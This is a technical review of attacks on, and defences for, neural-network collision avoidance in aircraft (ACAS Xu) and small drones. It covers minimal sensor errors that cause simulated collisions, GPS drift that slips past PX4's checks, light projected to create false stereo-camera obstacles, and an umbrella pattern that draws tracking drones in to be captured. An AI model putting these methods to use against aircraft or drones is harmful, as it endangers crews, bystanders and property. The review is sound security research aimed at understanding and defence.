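| Size of the networks | 3.22 MiB | 1.44 MiB |
| Size of the stored corrections | 1.54 MiB | 221.40 MiB |
| Training time on a workstation | 77 hours | 269 hours |
| Time per decision on the processor | 20 microseconds | 46 microseconds |

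Speed is not a problem, since ACAS X updates its advisory only about once a second. The main drawback is memory use. For VCAS, the corrections take up 99.4% of the space, because a 2% error rate over 36 million grid points means storing some 800,000 corrections. The total still fits within the 512 MB of a recent flight management computer, and Christensen and colleagues estimate that a more compact format would reduce it to about 20 MiB.

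A safety net removes the kind of fault that Reluplex and Marabou are used to find. Because the system rounds every input to the nearest grid point, there can be no region of wrong advisories between grid points, and knowing the network's weights does not help an attacker. A small change in input still changes the advisory at the borders between advisories, which now lie midway between grid points.

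Rounding also introduces error. The HCAS grid has 41 values for each angle, nine degrees apart, so the direction the system acts on can be wrong by up to 4.5 degrees even when nobody interferes. The original tables instead blend the scores of neighbouring grid points, so a safety net may disagree with the system it replaces between grid points, where the guarantee of complete agreement does not apply. Christensen and colleagues describe an earlier safety net that avoided this by proving agreement over continuous boxes of inputs. However, it covered only fixed speeds and the moment when vertical separation is lost, and its networks took up 122 to 218 MB.

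It is uncertain whether the method would be practical for a complete system. HCAS fixes the speed of both aircraft at 200 feet per second, whereas the ACAS Xu standard covers speeds up to 600 knots. Christensen and colleagues estimate that the full specification would require about 1.2 billion states per network on a similarly fine grid. If a network erred in 0.35% of these states, as the HCAS networks do on their much smaller grid, it would need about four million stored corrections. Each HCAS network needs fewer than 200.

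## Simulated encounters in which false inputs lead to a collision

A single wrong advisory usually does little harm, because the system issues another about a second later. Suppose an ownship flying at 200 feet per second (about 118 knots) should fly straight but receives a false "strong right" advisory. In one second it turns 3 degrees and drifts about 5 feet sideways. If the next advisory turns it back, it ends up on its old heading about 10 feet from its original path, a small distance compared with the 500 feet that defines an NMAC. To cause a collision, an attacker usually must cause a long series of wrong advisories, or a single one that comes too late to correct.

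The loop can also prolong a mistake, because the prototype networks tend to repeat their previous advisory. Researchers therefore use a closed-loop analysis, in which each advisory moves the aircraft and so changes the next input:

$$x(t+1) = h\bigl(x(t),\; g(f(x(t)+\delta(t)))\bigr)$$

Here $x(t)$ is the true state of the encounter at second $t$, and $\delta(t)$ is the measurement error, whether from noise or an attacker. The network $f$ takes $x(t)+\delta(t)$ and returns five scores. The function $g$ picks the advisory with the best score, and $h$ moves both aircraft forward by one second. Because $h$ uses the aircraft's true state, an attacker can affect the flight only by changing the advisory. Tests of local robustness examine $g(f(x+\delta))$ for a single $x$, without simulating the motion that follows.

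The studies below count any NMAC as a collision.

### Collisions with no attacker

In 2020, Clavière and colleagues noted that nobody had proved the prototype ACAS Xu networks free of collisions from every starting position. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, attempted that proof and found collisions. They set the input error $\delta(t)$ to zero, had the intruder fly straight at a constant speed, and had the ownship follow every advisory exactly and immediately. Sensor error and pilot delay therefore could not have caused the collisions.

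Bak and Tran worked backwards from all possible collisions, which they divided into 1,267,200 groups according to the aircraft's positions, speeds and headings, the previous advisory, and whether the vertical gap was closing. For each group, they calculated where the aircraft must have been one second earlier. They ran the network on those earlier states and kept only the ones in which it would have given the advisory that led to the collision. They repeated this second by second. If no earlier states remained, the collisions in that group could not happen. If the search reached a state in which the aircraft were more than 60,760 feet (10 nautical miles) apart, beyond the system's operating range, they had found a complete path from a normal start to a collision.

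Because the earlier states form a continuous set, Bak and Tran rounded them to a grid so that they could run the network a finite number of times. A collision in the rounded system might be an artefact of the rounding, so they replayed each one on the original network and used a finer grid if the collision disappeared. The collisions they report therefore happen in the original system, but their proofs of safety cover only the rounded one.

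The search usually found a genuine collision in less than a minute. Bak and Tran print four.

| Encounter | Ownship speed | Intruder speed | Duration | What the network did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast intruder from the side | 83 knots | 660 knots | about 1 minute | turned as soon as the intruder came into range, but the ownship was too slow to get clear |
| Tail chase | 68 knots | 652 knots | about 1 minute | turned the ownship back into the intruder's path |
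| Fast ownship | 571 knots | 710 knots | 75 seconds | kept turning right in the last seconds |
| Slow intruder | 66 knots | 231 knots | 159 seconds | switched from weak left to strong right late in the encounter |

In the tail chase, the system caused the collision. The starting positions and speeds imply that the aircraft would have passed more than 4,000 feet apart if neither had turned. Instead, the network turned the ownship right for almost a minute, until the two were 254 feet apart. Bak and Tran point out that a system can have a low risk ratio and still create collisions like this one.

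The slow-intruder case probably has a different cause. The switch from left to right came when the intruder's direction, measured from the ownship's nose, passed from −180 to +180 degrees. Both numbers mean "directly behind", but they are at opposite ends of the network's input scale. An attacker could exploit this because, when an intruder is almost directly behind, an error of a fraction of a degree can move the input from one end of the scale to the other.

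Three of the four intruders flew faster than 600 knots, the top speed the ACAS Xu standard covers. The fourth flew at an ordinary 231 knots, so unrealistic speeds cannot explain all the collisions. To prove the rounded system safe against intruders of every speed, Bak and Tran had to restrict the ownship to 592 to 711 knots, a range mostly above the standard's limit. They also checked for collisions only once a second. Two aircraft closing at 1,000 feet per second can enter and leave the 500-foot circle between checks, so the method may have missed some collisions.

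Random simulation alone would have made the system look much safer. Bak and Tran ran 100 batches of 1.5 million random encounters at equal altitude and found an average of 17 collisions per batch. With the aircraft at different altitudes and the vertical gap closing, the average was 0.07. Every collision in the 150 million equal-altitude encounters involved an intruder flying at about 550 knots or faster, although the backward search had found a collision with an intruder at 231 knots. Random testing will rarely find such cases, but a hostile pilot who knew the network could search for them and fly one without sending any false signal.

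### When researchers could guarantee safety

Three years earlier, Julian and Kochenderfer had guaranteed the safety of two simpler systems of their own, VerticalCAS and HorizontalCAS. They divided the possible encounters into small cells and used a solver to find every advisory the network might give in each cell. Working forwards, they then marked every cell the aircraft could reach a second later, assuming that any of those advisories could come from any point in the cell. They repeated this until the set of reachable cells stopped changing or included a near mid-air collision (NMAC). The method overestimates where the aircraft can go, so a finding that the system is safe is reliable, but a finding that it is unsafe may be a false alarm.

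HorizontalCAS, which advises turns, was verified as safe only under narrow conditions. The ownship flew at 200 feet per second and the intruder at 185, the ownship turned exactly as advised, and the intruder never turned. Under these conditions, the aircraft always stayed at least 1,046 feet apart. Slight variation in turn rates removed the guarantee. Julian and Kochenderfer regained a tolerance of 0.2 degrees per second by training new networks that alert more often. When they gave both aircraft the same speed, they could not verify safety. They note that the method cannot in general guarantee safety against an intruder as agile as the ownship, since such an intruder can chase the ownship into a near midair collision.

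VerticalCAS, which advises climbs and descents, tolerated more. With an intruder in level flight, the guarantee held when the ownship's vertical acceleration differed from the expected value by 5 feet per second squared, but failed at 6. At 5, the smallest separation at the critical moment fell from 390 feet to 101.

These guarantees do not conflict with the collisions that Bak and Tran found, which occur at other speeds. When Bak and Tran applied their backward search to the larger prototype networks at the same two speeds, 200 and 185 feet per second, they found no collisions in the rounded system. *Evaluation of Neural Network Verification Methods for Air to Air Collision Avoidance*, by Manzanas Lopez, Johnson and colleagues, also proves the prototype safe in ten types of encounter at equal altitude. The proofs allow the starting position to vary, for example by 5,000 feet either way along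 one axis and 200 feet along the other. In seven of the ten, the earlier method of Clavière and colleagues could verify only 75% of the same area. But the analysis assumes that the network always receives the true positions, so the proofs do not cover a false signal.

Julian and Kochenderfer tried to prove HorizontalCAS safe even when the intruder's measured position was wrong by up to 5% of its distance, in any direction and differently every second. A proof would have covered every attacker who stays within that limit, however much the attacker knew, but they could not obtain one. In many cells the network might advise either a strong left or a strong right turn, so the analysis could not rule out an aircraft reversing repeatedly until it reaches an NMAC. The method overestimates what can happen, so this result does not show that such an encounter is possible.

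A three-second pilot delay had caused the same problem in VerticalCAS, and Julian and Kochenderfer restored the guarantee by forbidding a second reversal. They suggest the same remedy for sensor error but do not report a proof that it works in that case. The remedy might also do harm during an attack, because an attacker who triggered the first reversal with a false signal would have used up the only one the system was allowed.

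### The smallest errors that cause a collision

A failed proof does not reveal how large the errors would have to be. Krish, Mata and colleagues (2024), in *Provable observation noise robustness for neural network control systems*, set out to calculate the smallest errors that steer an aircraft into a collision. They measure an attack by its largest single error:

$$\Delta = \max_t \|\delta(t)\|_\infty$$

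Each measurement is first divided by its full range, so $\Delta$ is a percentage. By this measure, an attack that needs a 0.6% error fifty times is no larger than one that needs it once.

With five advisories and 20 decisions, there are about 95 trillion possible sequences of advisories, too many to try them all, so Krish and colleagues use a tree search. Each point in the tree is a state of the encounter, with one branch for each advisory. The advisory that the network gives on true measurements requires no error. For every other advisory, they find the smallest error that would make the network choose it by calling a solver repeatedly with larger or smaller limits until they have the threshold to within 0.01% of the range. The search always extends the unexplored branch with the smallest error, wherever it is in the tree, and stops when it reaches a collision.

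For example, there might be two routes to a collision. Route A needs errors of 0%, 0.2% and 0.9%, and route B needs 0.5%, 0.6% and 0.6%. The search starts along route A because its first two steps need smaller errors. The next step on route A needs 0.9%, more than the 0.5% at the start of route B, so the search switches to route B and follows it to the collision. The answer is 0.6%, the largest error on route B, even though route B's errors add up to more than route A's.

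The search always takes the available step that requires the smallest error, so the route it returns has the smallest maximum error that can lead to a collision. Suppose it returned a route whose largest error is $\Delta$ when another route to a collision needed only errors smaller than $\Delta$. It would have taken every step of that other route before any step requiring $\Delta$, so it would have reached a collision and stopped before completing the route it returned. A search that stops early is also useful, because every error level it has exhausted is too small to cause a collision within the time considered.

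For ACAS Xu, Krish and colleagues searched backwards from a collision. They chose a point on the 500-foot circle around the intruder and a heading for the ownship, then searched for earlier states and advisories that could have led there. The search ended when it reached a state from which the network would give "clear of conflict" twice in a row, which they treated as a safe start. Starting from collisions is more efficient because they occupy a much smaller region than the possible starting positions. A backward search also needs no time limit, whereas a forward search from a safe start could follow a well-trained network indefinitely without reaching a collision.

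The proof covers one collision at a time, so Krish and colleagues had to sample positions and headings around the circle to find the most vulnerable one. The smallest error they found was 0.63%. They also tried Bayesian optimisation, which uses the results so far to choose the next point to test. It needed about 110 searches to get close to that minimum, against more than 200 for random sampling, but it settled on 0.65% and missed the lowest point because values change abruptly nearby. Because of these abrupt changes, a finer sample might well find an error below 0.63%, which has not been proven to be the smallest possible.

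### What the successful attacks have in common

Krish and colleagues allowed errors in the intruder's distance, direction and heading, and held the speeds of both aircraft fixed. They kept only starting states that would have been safe without interference, so they can attribute the collisions to the errors.

No attack succeeded with an error lasting only one second. Most of the ACAS Xu attacks needed errors in more than 75% of the time steps, and the largest error tended to come shortly before the collision. This agrees with the calculation for a single wrong turn. The attacker has to sustain the false signal for most of the encounter, which gives a crew, a controller or a monitoring program more time to notice it.

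The network was most sensitive to errors in the intruder's direction. The smallest successful attack on direction alone needed an error of 4.96 degrees, or 1.38% of its full range. Attacks that left direction unchanged needed much larger errors. If a designer can protect only one measurement, this result suggests choosing direction, at least for this network.

None of the collisions that Krish and colleagues sampled began with a tail chase. Bak and Tran found a tail chase that ended in a collision without any input error, but their intruder was almost ten times as fast as the ownship. A study that fixes the speeds cannot reveal weaknesses that appear only at other speeds. The jump in angle directly behind the ownship, from 179 to −179 degrees, may also matter. Software that treats the angle as an ordinary number counts this 2-degree change as an error of 358 degrees. A search that measures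 error this way would overlook what may be the attack that needs the smallest error in a tail chase.

### One per cent in feet and degrees

In the main result, errors under 1% of the range led to collisions, which makes the attack sound impossible to notice. Bak and Tran give the prototype's ranges, which can be used to convert the percentages into physical errors.

| Measurement | Full range | 1% | 0.63% |
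|---|---|---|---|
| Distance | 60,760 feet | 608 feet | 383 feet |
| Direction or heading | 360 degrees | 3.6 degrees | 2.3 degrees |

A distance error of 383 feet is most of the 500 feet that define an NMAC. It hardly matters when the intruder is 10 nautical miles away, but at 2,000 feet it is 19% of the true distance. The effect of an angle error grows with distance. An error of 2.3 degrees shifts the intruder's apparent position sideways by about 80 feet at 2,000 feet, and by about 2,400 feet at 10 nautical miles.

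Percentages of a range are also a poor way to compare systems. Krish and colleagues tested a second aircraft task, in which a wingman flies in formation with a leader. The smallest error that made an attack succeed there was less than 100 feet, smaller than the equivalent error for ACAS Xu. But the ranges in the formation task are much shorter, so this error was 7.1% of the range, which makes the system look far more robust than ACAS Xu. The 7.1% figure also contradicts the paper's general claim of errors under 1%.

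Whether such errors fall within normal tolerance depends on the sensor. TCAS II gets only a rough direction from its antenna, which is enough for telling crews to climb or descend, and that imprecision could easily hide an error of 2.3 degrees. ACAS Xu also advises turns, which depend on direction, and it uses several kinds of sensor. A camera usually measures direction well and distance poorly. A tolerance from a TCAS II standard therefore can't be used to judge whether an error is acceptable in ACAS Xu, whose limits have to differ between sensors.

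When errors of this size are ordinary for a sensor, noise still does not routinely cause such collisions, because random errors vary in direction, while the attack needs a particular error at most steps. Even if noise had an even chance each second of pushing in the direction the attack needs, 20 such errors in a row would happen about once in a million tries. A sensor that meets its accuracy standard can therefore be safe against noise but still vulnerable to an attacker whose errors are no larger than that noise.

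### From the simulation to an attacker

The 0.63% figure is for the collision that needed the smallest error in the sample. Other collisions around the same circle needed larger errors, and from some starting positions no error under 1% led to a collision. An attacker who cannot choose how two aircraft meet may need much larger errors or find no attack. Someone who flies the intruder, or waits near a busy route, has more choice of encounters.

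Krish and colleagues also assume that the attacker has complete knowledge, including the network's weights and the exact positions of both aircraft every second. The attacker can set a different error in distance, direction and heading each time, although a real transmitter cannot set these errors independently. The knowledge may be easier to obtain than this control over the errors, since an attacker with a copy of the network could track the aircraft from the positions they broadcast.

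Such an attacker may not need the exhaustive search. Krish and colleagues compared their method with three existing attacks in a standard test, balancing a pole on a moving cart. In trials where the true minimum was 1.6%, an attack that learned by trial and error first succeeded at 1.65% and always succeeded at 2.5%. The two simpler attacks needed more than 13%. A learned attack can evidently come close to the minimum, although a pole on a cart is a far simpler system than two aircraft.

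Attacks that use the smallest possible errors may also fail against a slightly different controller. Krish and colleagues simplified the formation task so that the controller chose from a short list of actions, as their method requires. When they replayed the successful false measurements against the original controller, which steers continuously, the aircraft came close to the collision distance but never collided. The prototype ACAS Xu networks differ from the lookup tables in many turning encounters, so an attack computed for one could likewise fail against the other. An attacker able to introduce larger errors would have more margin for such differences.

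The intruder in these simulations is simpler than a real one. Bak and Tran have it fly straight, and Krish and colleagues hold its speed constant. A crew that sees the ownship turning towards them would probably turn away, and an intruder with its own collision-avoidance system would get advisories based on its own measurements, which the attacker may not have altered. But an intruder can also turn the wrong way by accident, so the minimum for a straight-flying intruder cannot be relied on for one that manoeuvres.

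The most important omission is probably the filter between the sensors and the decision. According to Manzanas Lopez and colleagues, ACAS Xu uses an unscented Kalman filter, which predicts where the intruder should be and corrects the prediction with each new measurement. The prototype networks in these studies receive the measurements directly. With a filter $F$, the network would instead receive an estimate $\hat{x}$ that depends on the previous one:

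$$\hat{x}(t) = F\bigl(\hat{x}(t-1),\; x(t)+\delta(t)\bigr)$$

If a simple filter gives each new measurement a weight of 30%, a single distance error of 383 feet moves the estimate by only 115 feet. If the attacker repeats the same error for five seconds, the estimate is wrong by almost 320 feet, and it stays wrong for a while after the attack ends. The filter therefore reduces errors that vary between measurements more than errors that stay constant. Krish and colleagues calculate each false measurement separately, so their errors may well vary in this way, and a filter could defeat many of the attacks they found.

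The proof also fails if a filter is used, because the tree search assumes that the error needed for each branch depends only on the current state. With a filter, an error now changes how large an error is needed to cause a wrong advisory later, so the search would have to track the filter's estimates as well as the aircraft. The smallest successful error could then be higher or lower than 0.63%.

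Other researchers have begun to extend the safety guarantee to cover errors in the state estimate. Lan (2023), in *Safety Monitoring and Alert for Neural Network-Enabled Control Systems*, designs an observer that calculates upper and lower bounds on the true state despite disturbances and measurement noise. MIT's Aerospace Controls Laboratory describes GUARDIAN, a safety filter for systems in which a neural network estimates the state. While the system runs, verification tools bound how far a perturbed observation could have shifted the estimate, and the filter changes the control command if any state within those bounds would be unsafe. Both are general methods for control systems, not results about ACAS Xu, and both require designers to set a limit on the error in advance. A spoofed signal can exceed a limit set near the sensor's ordinary noise, but a limit wide enough to cover spoofing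 may make the aircraft manoeuvre for intruders that pose no threat.

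## Simulation and flight tests of attacks on small drones

The collision-avoidance prototypes in the simulated encounters had no filter to smooth or reject the measurements they received. Some studies of small drones include the autopilot's check for false positions, and two included flights with real drones. What an attacker can achieve depends on whether the attack reaches the drone's position estimate, its cameras or the commands to its motors.

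### How a learned policy turns an image into a flight command

In reinforcement learning, a neural network learns to fly by trial and error. It controls a simulated drone through many flights, and training reinforces choices that earn a high reward, such as those that bring the drone closer to its goal without hitting anything. Researchers call the trained network a policy. At each step, the policy receives the distance and direction to the goal, but no map. It also receives a depth image, in which every pixel gives the distance to the nearest surface.

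Jung, Hong and Yoon (2025), in *GPS Spoofing Attacks on AI-based Navigation Systems with Obstacle Avoidance in UAV*, describe a structure that most recent systems share. The network's early layers condense the depth image into a short list of features. The distance and direction to the goal join this list near the end, and the last layers turn the combined list into a speed and a turn. The drone cannot see its goal, so it calculates both numbers from its estimated position $p$ and its heading $\psi$:

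$$d = \|p_{\text{goal}} - p\|, \qquad \theta = \text{direction}(p_{\text{goal}} - p) - \psi$$

A false satellite signal changes $p$, and with it $d$ and $\theta$, while the depth image stays correct.

Suppose a drone is 10 metres from a wall and its goal is 60 metres away, behind the wall. A good policy steers the drone around the wall. If the goal were only 8 metres away, in front of the wall, the same policy should steer it straight ahead. The depth image is identical in both cases, so the policy can only choose the right command from the distance to the goal. A false position that makes the goal seem nearer can therefore send the drone towards a wall that is still visible in its depth image.

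Jung and colleagues also suspect that the position has a large influence because it enters the network close to the output. This explanation is plausible, but they did not test it against a network with a different structure.

### False positions that the autopilot accepts

The policy gets its position from the autopilot. Jung and colleagues studied PX4, a widely used open-source autopilot. Like the filter in ACAS Xu, PX4 predicts a position and corrects the prediction with each new satellite reading. It ignores readings that are too far from the prediction, and a long run of such readings suggests a fault or an attack.

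This check catches sudden jumps but is weak against slow drift, because each false reading that PX4 accepts also moves the prediction it will use to judge the next one. In simulation, the team shifted PX4's estimate by about a metre per second without triggering a rejection. (The paper gives the size of the shift in two places with values ten times apart. Its plot, which shows a drift of nearly 40 metres in 35 seconds, agrees with the smaller value.)

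The team then tested two attackers against a policy flying in a realistic simulator. The first could set any position at any moment and knew both the policy and what the camera saw. It could try positions until one produced a command towards an obstacle, and the drone collided. The second, more realistic attacker had to keep the drift within the limit found for PX4 and knew only the drone's true position, not the policy. It also caused collisions, in two layouts. In both, the obstacle was 100 metres ahead and the goal 150 metres ahead, either directly behind the obstacle or 30 metres to the side. Without the attack, the drone reached its goal.

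The drift limit matters more for a fast drone. In the second layout, a straight line to the goal passes about 20 metres to the side of the obstacle's centre. An attacker who shifts the estimate sideways by one metre per second needs about 20 seconds to cover that distance, so a drone flying faster than 5 metres per second would pass the obstacle first. This calculation ignores the drone's own avoidance manoeuvres, which should make the attack harder, and the obstacle's width, which makes it easier.

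Jung and colleagues present the collisions as individual flight paths and report no crash rate, so their study shows that such a collision is possible in simulation, but not how often it would happen with other obstacles, speeds or policies. They also tested the autopilot and the policy in separate simulators, and linked them only by limiting the drift. In a complete drone, a sharp turn to avoid a wall would affect the autopilot's prediction and might make the false readings easier to detect. The attacker must also track the drone's true position throughout, by radar or by eye, which is difficult among buildings, where such a collision is most likely.

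### The gap between perceived and true clearance

A false position is also dangerous among other drones. Panda, Perrusquía and Guo (2025), in *Curriculum-Adapted Robust Reinforcement Learning for UAV Deconfliction in Adversarial Environments*, simulated a drone that crosses airspace with several moving obstacles, which stand for other drones on fixed routes. The obstacles broadcast their positions and speeds, and the drone finds its own position by satellite. The policy receives

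$$\Phi = \{\,p_{\text{goal}} - p,\;\; p_{\text{obs}} - p,\;\; v_{\text{obs}}\,\}$$

and decides how strongly the goal should attract the drone, how strongly the obstacles should repel it, and in which direction to pass them. Since $p$ appears in both of the first two terms, one false position misplaces the goal and every obstacle by the same amount.

In the more sophisticated of their two attacks, the false signal shifts the drone's estimated position directly away from the nearest obstacle. If the error is $b$, then

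$$\underbrace{\|p + b - p_{\text{obs}}\|}_{\text{perceived clearance}} = \underbrace{\|p - p_{\text{obs}}\|}_{\text{true clearance}} + \|b\|$$

If a drone is 2 metres from an obstacle but its estimated distance is off by 3 metres, it acts as though it had 5 metres of room. The repulsion that steers it away from the obstacle weakens, so the drone passes closer. The attacker increases the error gradually, and only near obstacles, to avoid detection.

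The error can also grow very large. Panda and colleagues cap it at 8 metres but give the size of the course in units of unstated length. If a unit is a metre, the course is about 13 metres long and the drone's protective radius is 1.5 metres, so the error can exceed half the length of the course.

Their defence trains the policy in stages. They begin with a policy that has already practised against an opponent interfering with its commands. They then falsify its observations with increasing strength, and at each stage keep its prediction errors similar to those of the previous stage. A prediction error here is the difference between the reward the network expected and its updated estimate one step later:

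$$\text{TD} = r + \gamma\, Q(\Phi', a') - Q(\Phi, a)$$

The method compares two stages by sorting equal numbers of these errors from each and averaging the differences between matching pairs. For example, if one stage has errors of 1 and 3 and the other has errors of 2 and 5, the differences are 1 and 2, so the distance is 1.5. The idea is that a policy whose estimates change gradually will not forget what it learned under weaker attacks. Training took a little over two hours on a workstation, and it adds no computation in flight.

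The staged policy was also tested against false satellite positions, a different disturbance from the falsified observations used in training. Under a constant position error, it reached the goal in time in 99% to 100% of test flights, compared with 20% to 24% for the best of the other robust policies. An ordinary policy with no robust training did better than those other robust policies but much worse than the staged policy. Training against one kind of disturbance can therefore make a policy perform worse against another.

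Success in this test means reaching the goal within 500 steps, whether or not the drone keeps clear of others. Panda and colleagues warn against reading success as a measure of safety. In the attack near obstacles, most policies still reached the goal. The staged policy needed up to 22% fewer steps than the best robust alternative and had the smallest gap between perceived and true clearance at every traffic density.

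The smaller gap is doubtful evidence for Panda and colleagues' conclusion that the policy estimates risk more accurately. The policy has no second source of position, so it cannot tell that the position it receives is false. By the equation above, the gap is roughly the size of the error at the closest point, and the error grows only while the drone is near an obstacle. A policy that keeps its distance or passes quickly will therefore have a smaller gap without being any better at recognising the deception. Flying that way does help, but it would help less against an attacker who started earlier.

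The paper also offers a mathematical guarantee that performance will fall only slightly if a new attack produces prediction errors similar to those in training. However, the proof uses an inequality in the wrong direction, assuming that attacks that produce similar prediction errors must put the drone in similar situations. Very different situations can produce the same errors, so the guarantee does not follow, although the test results may still hold.

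### Switching between policies

A drone could also carry several policies and switch between them. Panda and Guo (2025), in *Robust Policy Switching for Antifragile Reinforcement Learning for UAV Deconfliction*, trained four robust policies, each against an opponent with a different share of control over the drone's commands. The system favours the policy whose estimates of future reward change least under attack. It scores each policy, adds some randomness so that it still tries lower-scoring ones, and gives recent results more weight because the attack may change.

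In the main test, a simulated attacker used the policy itself to calculate false observations. Panda and Guo suggest that an attacker could learn to imitate the policy from the unencrypted positions that drones broadcast. In 100 simulated flights with four moving obstacles, switching raised the average reward by 50%. It also produced about 5% more conflict-free flights than adversarial training, which trains a single policy against attacks, and about 10% more than another robust method.

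The safety gain is much smaller than the gain in reward, which also counts short routes. The number of conflicts varied less from flight to flight with adversarial training than with switching, so an operator who mainly wants to avoid the worst flights might prefer adversarial training, even though it is less efficient.

Panda and Guo call their system "antifragile", meaning that it improves under attack, and claim to prove that its expected reward keeps rising. This cannot be true for a fixed set of policies, because switching between them can improve results only until the system settles on the best one. Switching also will not produce a policy that can handle a new attack if none of the existing policies can.

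They also tested a small position error, drawn at random at each step and meant to lengthen the route and make the drone easier to hijack. The switching system stayed closest to its intended path, but the error was only 0.04 to 0.06 units, compared with a protective radius of 1.5. The other study used an error of 0.05 units to compare versions of the staged policy. Errors this small hardly change the true clearance, so these tests provide little evidence about spoofing strong enough to push drones together.

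### Correcting commands before they reach the motors

A robust policy cannot stop an attacker who changes its commands after it issues them. *ASGARD* (Salehi and Pattabiraman, 2026) presents a guard designed for this case. The attacker must gain access to the drone's software and overwrite commands in memory, which is a much deeper intrusion than sending a false radio signal.

The guard is a small neural network between the policy and the motors. It receives the command, which may be false, along with a prediction of where the drone should go next and a summary of the drone's recent motion. It outputs an estimate of the intended command. In training, a "teacher" version learned the task with full information about each attack, and a "student" version learned to match it using only information available on board. The guard processes every command without first determining whether an attack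 is under way.

Salehi and Pattabiraman tested it on a simulated quadcopter against attacks on the commands for pitch (forward and backward motion), roll (sideways motion), thrust (climb and descent) and gain (overall speed). They compared it with a plain learned policy and with ARMOR, an earlier controller hardened against false sensor readings.

| Command attacked | Plain policy: completed / crashed | ARMOR: completed / crashed | ASGARD: completed / crashed |
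|---|---|---|---|
| Pitch | 18% / 69% | 25% / 57% | 95% / 0% |
| Roll | 19% / 80% | 23% / 75% | 94% / 0% |
| Thrust | 61% / 3% | 68% / 0% | 97% / 0% |
| Gain | 64% / 35% | 85% / 14% | 94% / 0% |
| All four together | 0% / 100% | 0% / 100% | 67% / 10% |

A mission counts as complete if the drone comes within 5 metres of its destination, which may be too generous near buildings. ARMOR's poor results are also unsurprising, since its designers built it to handle false measurements. The improvement over the plain policy is still large.

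The guard's performance varied more against attacks it had not been trained on. After training only on pitch attacks, it completed 80% of missions under roll attacks, 60% under thrust attacks and 91% under gain attacks. After training only on gain attacks, it completed 96% under thrust attacks but only 44% under pitch attacks. Against roll commands that drifted gradually, it completed every mission, while ARMOR crashed every time.

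There is less evidence on how the guard affects normal flight. Without attacks, the policy with the guard reached about the same training reward as the plain policy in fewer than half as many training steps. Salehi and Pattabiraman designed the guard to be small enough for real-time use, but they do not report how much delay it adds or how often it changes a correct command. Because the guard handles every command, a rare bad correction could endanger a drone that is not under attack, and such an error could easily go unnoticed in an average reward.

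Salehi and Pattabiraman's threat model also gives the guard more protection than it might have on a real drone. It assumes that an attacker cannot alter the networks, which are stored in read-only memory, but can overwrite commands because these change constantly. The guard's output is also a constantly changing command, so an attacker who can write to that memory location too could replace the command after the guard has corrected it. Salehi and Pattabiraman claim only that the guard's position shortens the time available for tampering, not that it prevents tampering.

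The guard also does not help against false positions, which Salehi and Pattabiraman exclude from their study. If the drone is using a false position, the policy's intended command is already wrong, and the guard would pass it on unchanged.

### False obstacles made of light

Many commercial drones avoid obstacles with a separate system rather than a learned policy. This system stops the drone or moves it away when the cameras detect something close, even if the pilot is pushing the stick forward. It prevents a false position from steering the drone into a wall that the cameras clearly detect, but a false obstacle can make the system override the pilot.

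Zhou, Yan and colleagues (2021), in *DoubleStar*, showed this on a flying drone. Such drones measure distance with a stereo camera, which has two lenses side by side. Software looks for the same point in both images and measures how far it shifts from one to the other. With lenses a distance $B$ apart and a focal length $f$, a shift of $D$ means a distance of

$$z = \frac{fB}{D}$$

Suppose $f$ is 700 pixels and $B$ is 10 centimetres. A shift of 7 pixels then means the object is 10 metres away, and a shift of 140 pixels means it is half a metre away. The distance is only correct if the software matches the same point in both images. Zhou and colleagues projected bright light at the drone so that the software matched two bright spots, or two reflections inside the lenses, that did not belong to the same point. The software then detected an obstacle that did not exist.

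The attack needs no access to the drone, its images or its software, so it is much less demanding than attacks that require a copy of the policy. Zhou and colleagues tested it on two stereo cameras made for robots and drones, in a simulation with the open-source autopilot ArduPilot, and on a DJI Phantom 4 Pro V2 in flight. It worked from up to 15 metres away at night and 8 metres in daylight. The false obstacles appeared at distances from half a metre to 16 metres, which covers the whole range that the DJI drone's avoidance system uses. In one daytime flight, light from 7 metres away produced an obstacle that seemed half a metre from the drone.

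The flying drone stopped suddenly or drifted away from the false obstacle, and combining the cameras with other sensors did not prevent this. Zhou and colleagues also describe how an attacker might hide a real obstacle, such as a tree, by changing its apparent distance. Stopping in mid-air is much less dangerous than flying into a tree, and the team showed precise control over a drone's path only in simulation. But a drifting drone can still hit something on a side that its cameras do not cover.

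The range depends strongly on the light, because the projected beams have to stand out against the background. Daylight, when most drones fly, roughly halved the range. The tests also used a drone model that is now old, so the distances don't establish limits for current drones with different cameras and software.

### Drawing in a drone that follows people

Some drones can follow a person automatically. *FlyTrap* (Xie, Fakih and colleagues, 2025) exploited the way such drones keep a constant distance from the person. The tracking software draws a box around the person in each image. If the box shrinks, as it does when the person moves away, the drone flies closer until the box is back to its original size.

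A person of height $H$ at distance $d$ appears in the image with a height of about $fH/d$. Suppose the drone normally keeps a distance $d_0$, and a printed pattern makes the software draw the box at a fraction $k$ of its correct size. The drone stops moving when the false box looks right:

$$k\,\frac{fH}{d} = \frac{fH}{d_0} \quad\Longrightarrow\quad d = k\,d_0$$

If the box is half its proper size, a drone that should stay 10 metres away settles at 5. To bring the drone within a metre, an attacker has to shrink the box to a tenth of its proper size. A pattern that works only at the original distance would stop working before the drone got that close. Xie and colleagues printed their pattern on an umbrella and designed it to keep shrinking the box as the drone approaches. They also made the false boxes change smoothly from one image to the next, because software that checks for consistency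 would detect a sudden jump.

The team first built its own tracking drone, using software it knew in detail. In every physical test, the umbrella drew the drone close enough for an attacker to capture it, interfere with its sensors or make it crash. The team then tested three commercial drones, the DJI Mini 4 Pro, the DJI NEO and the HoverAir X1, without knowing their software. The attack worked on these too, and demonstrations ended with drones captured or crashed. The 100% success rate applies only to the home-built drone. The commercial results suggest that the weakness is widespread, but they are weaker evidence of how often an attack would succeed.

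The attack suits drones that follow people from within about 20 metres, the usual range for consumer models. That is farther than the 8 metres at which Zhou and colleagues could create false obstacles in daylight, so an attacker might use an umbrella to bring a drone into range of the lights. Xie and colleagues mention this combination and the net as possible uses.

Police and stalkers both use tracking drones, so the person holding the umbrella may be an attacker or may be defending themselves. Xie and colleagues note that someone being followed by a drone could capture it to identify its pilot. A drone that crashes beside the person holding the umbrella could also injure them.

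### What worked outside the simulator

| What the attacker changes | Where researchers tested it | Main effect |
|---|---|---|
| Position, against learned obstacle avoidance | two separate simulators | collisions in two layouts, with no crash rate |
| Position, among other drones | simulator | missed goals, longer flights and false clearance |
| Commands to the motors | simulator | crashes in 3% to 100% of missions with the plain policy |
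| Distances measured by stereo cameras | simulator, bench and flight | sudden stops and drift |
| Apparent size of a tracked person | flight, including three commercial drones | close approach, capture and crash |

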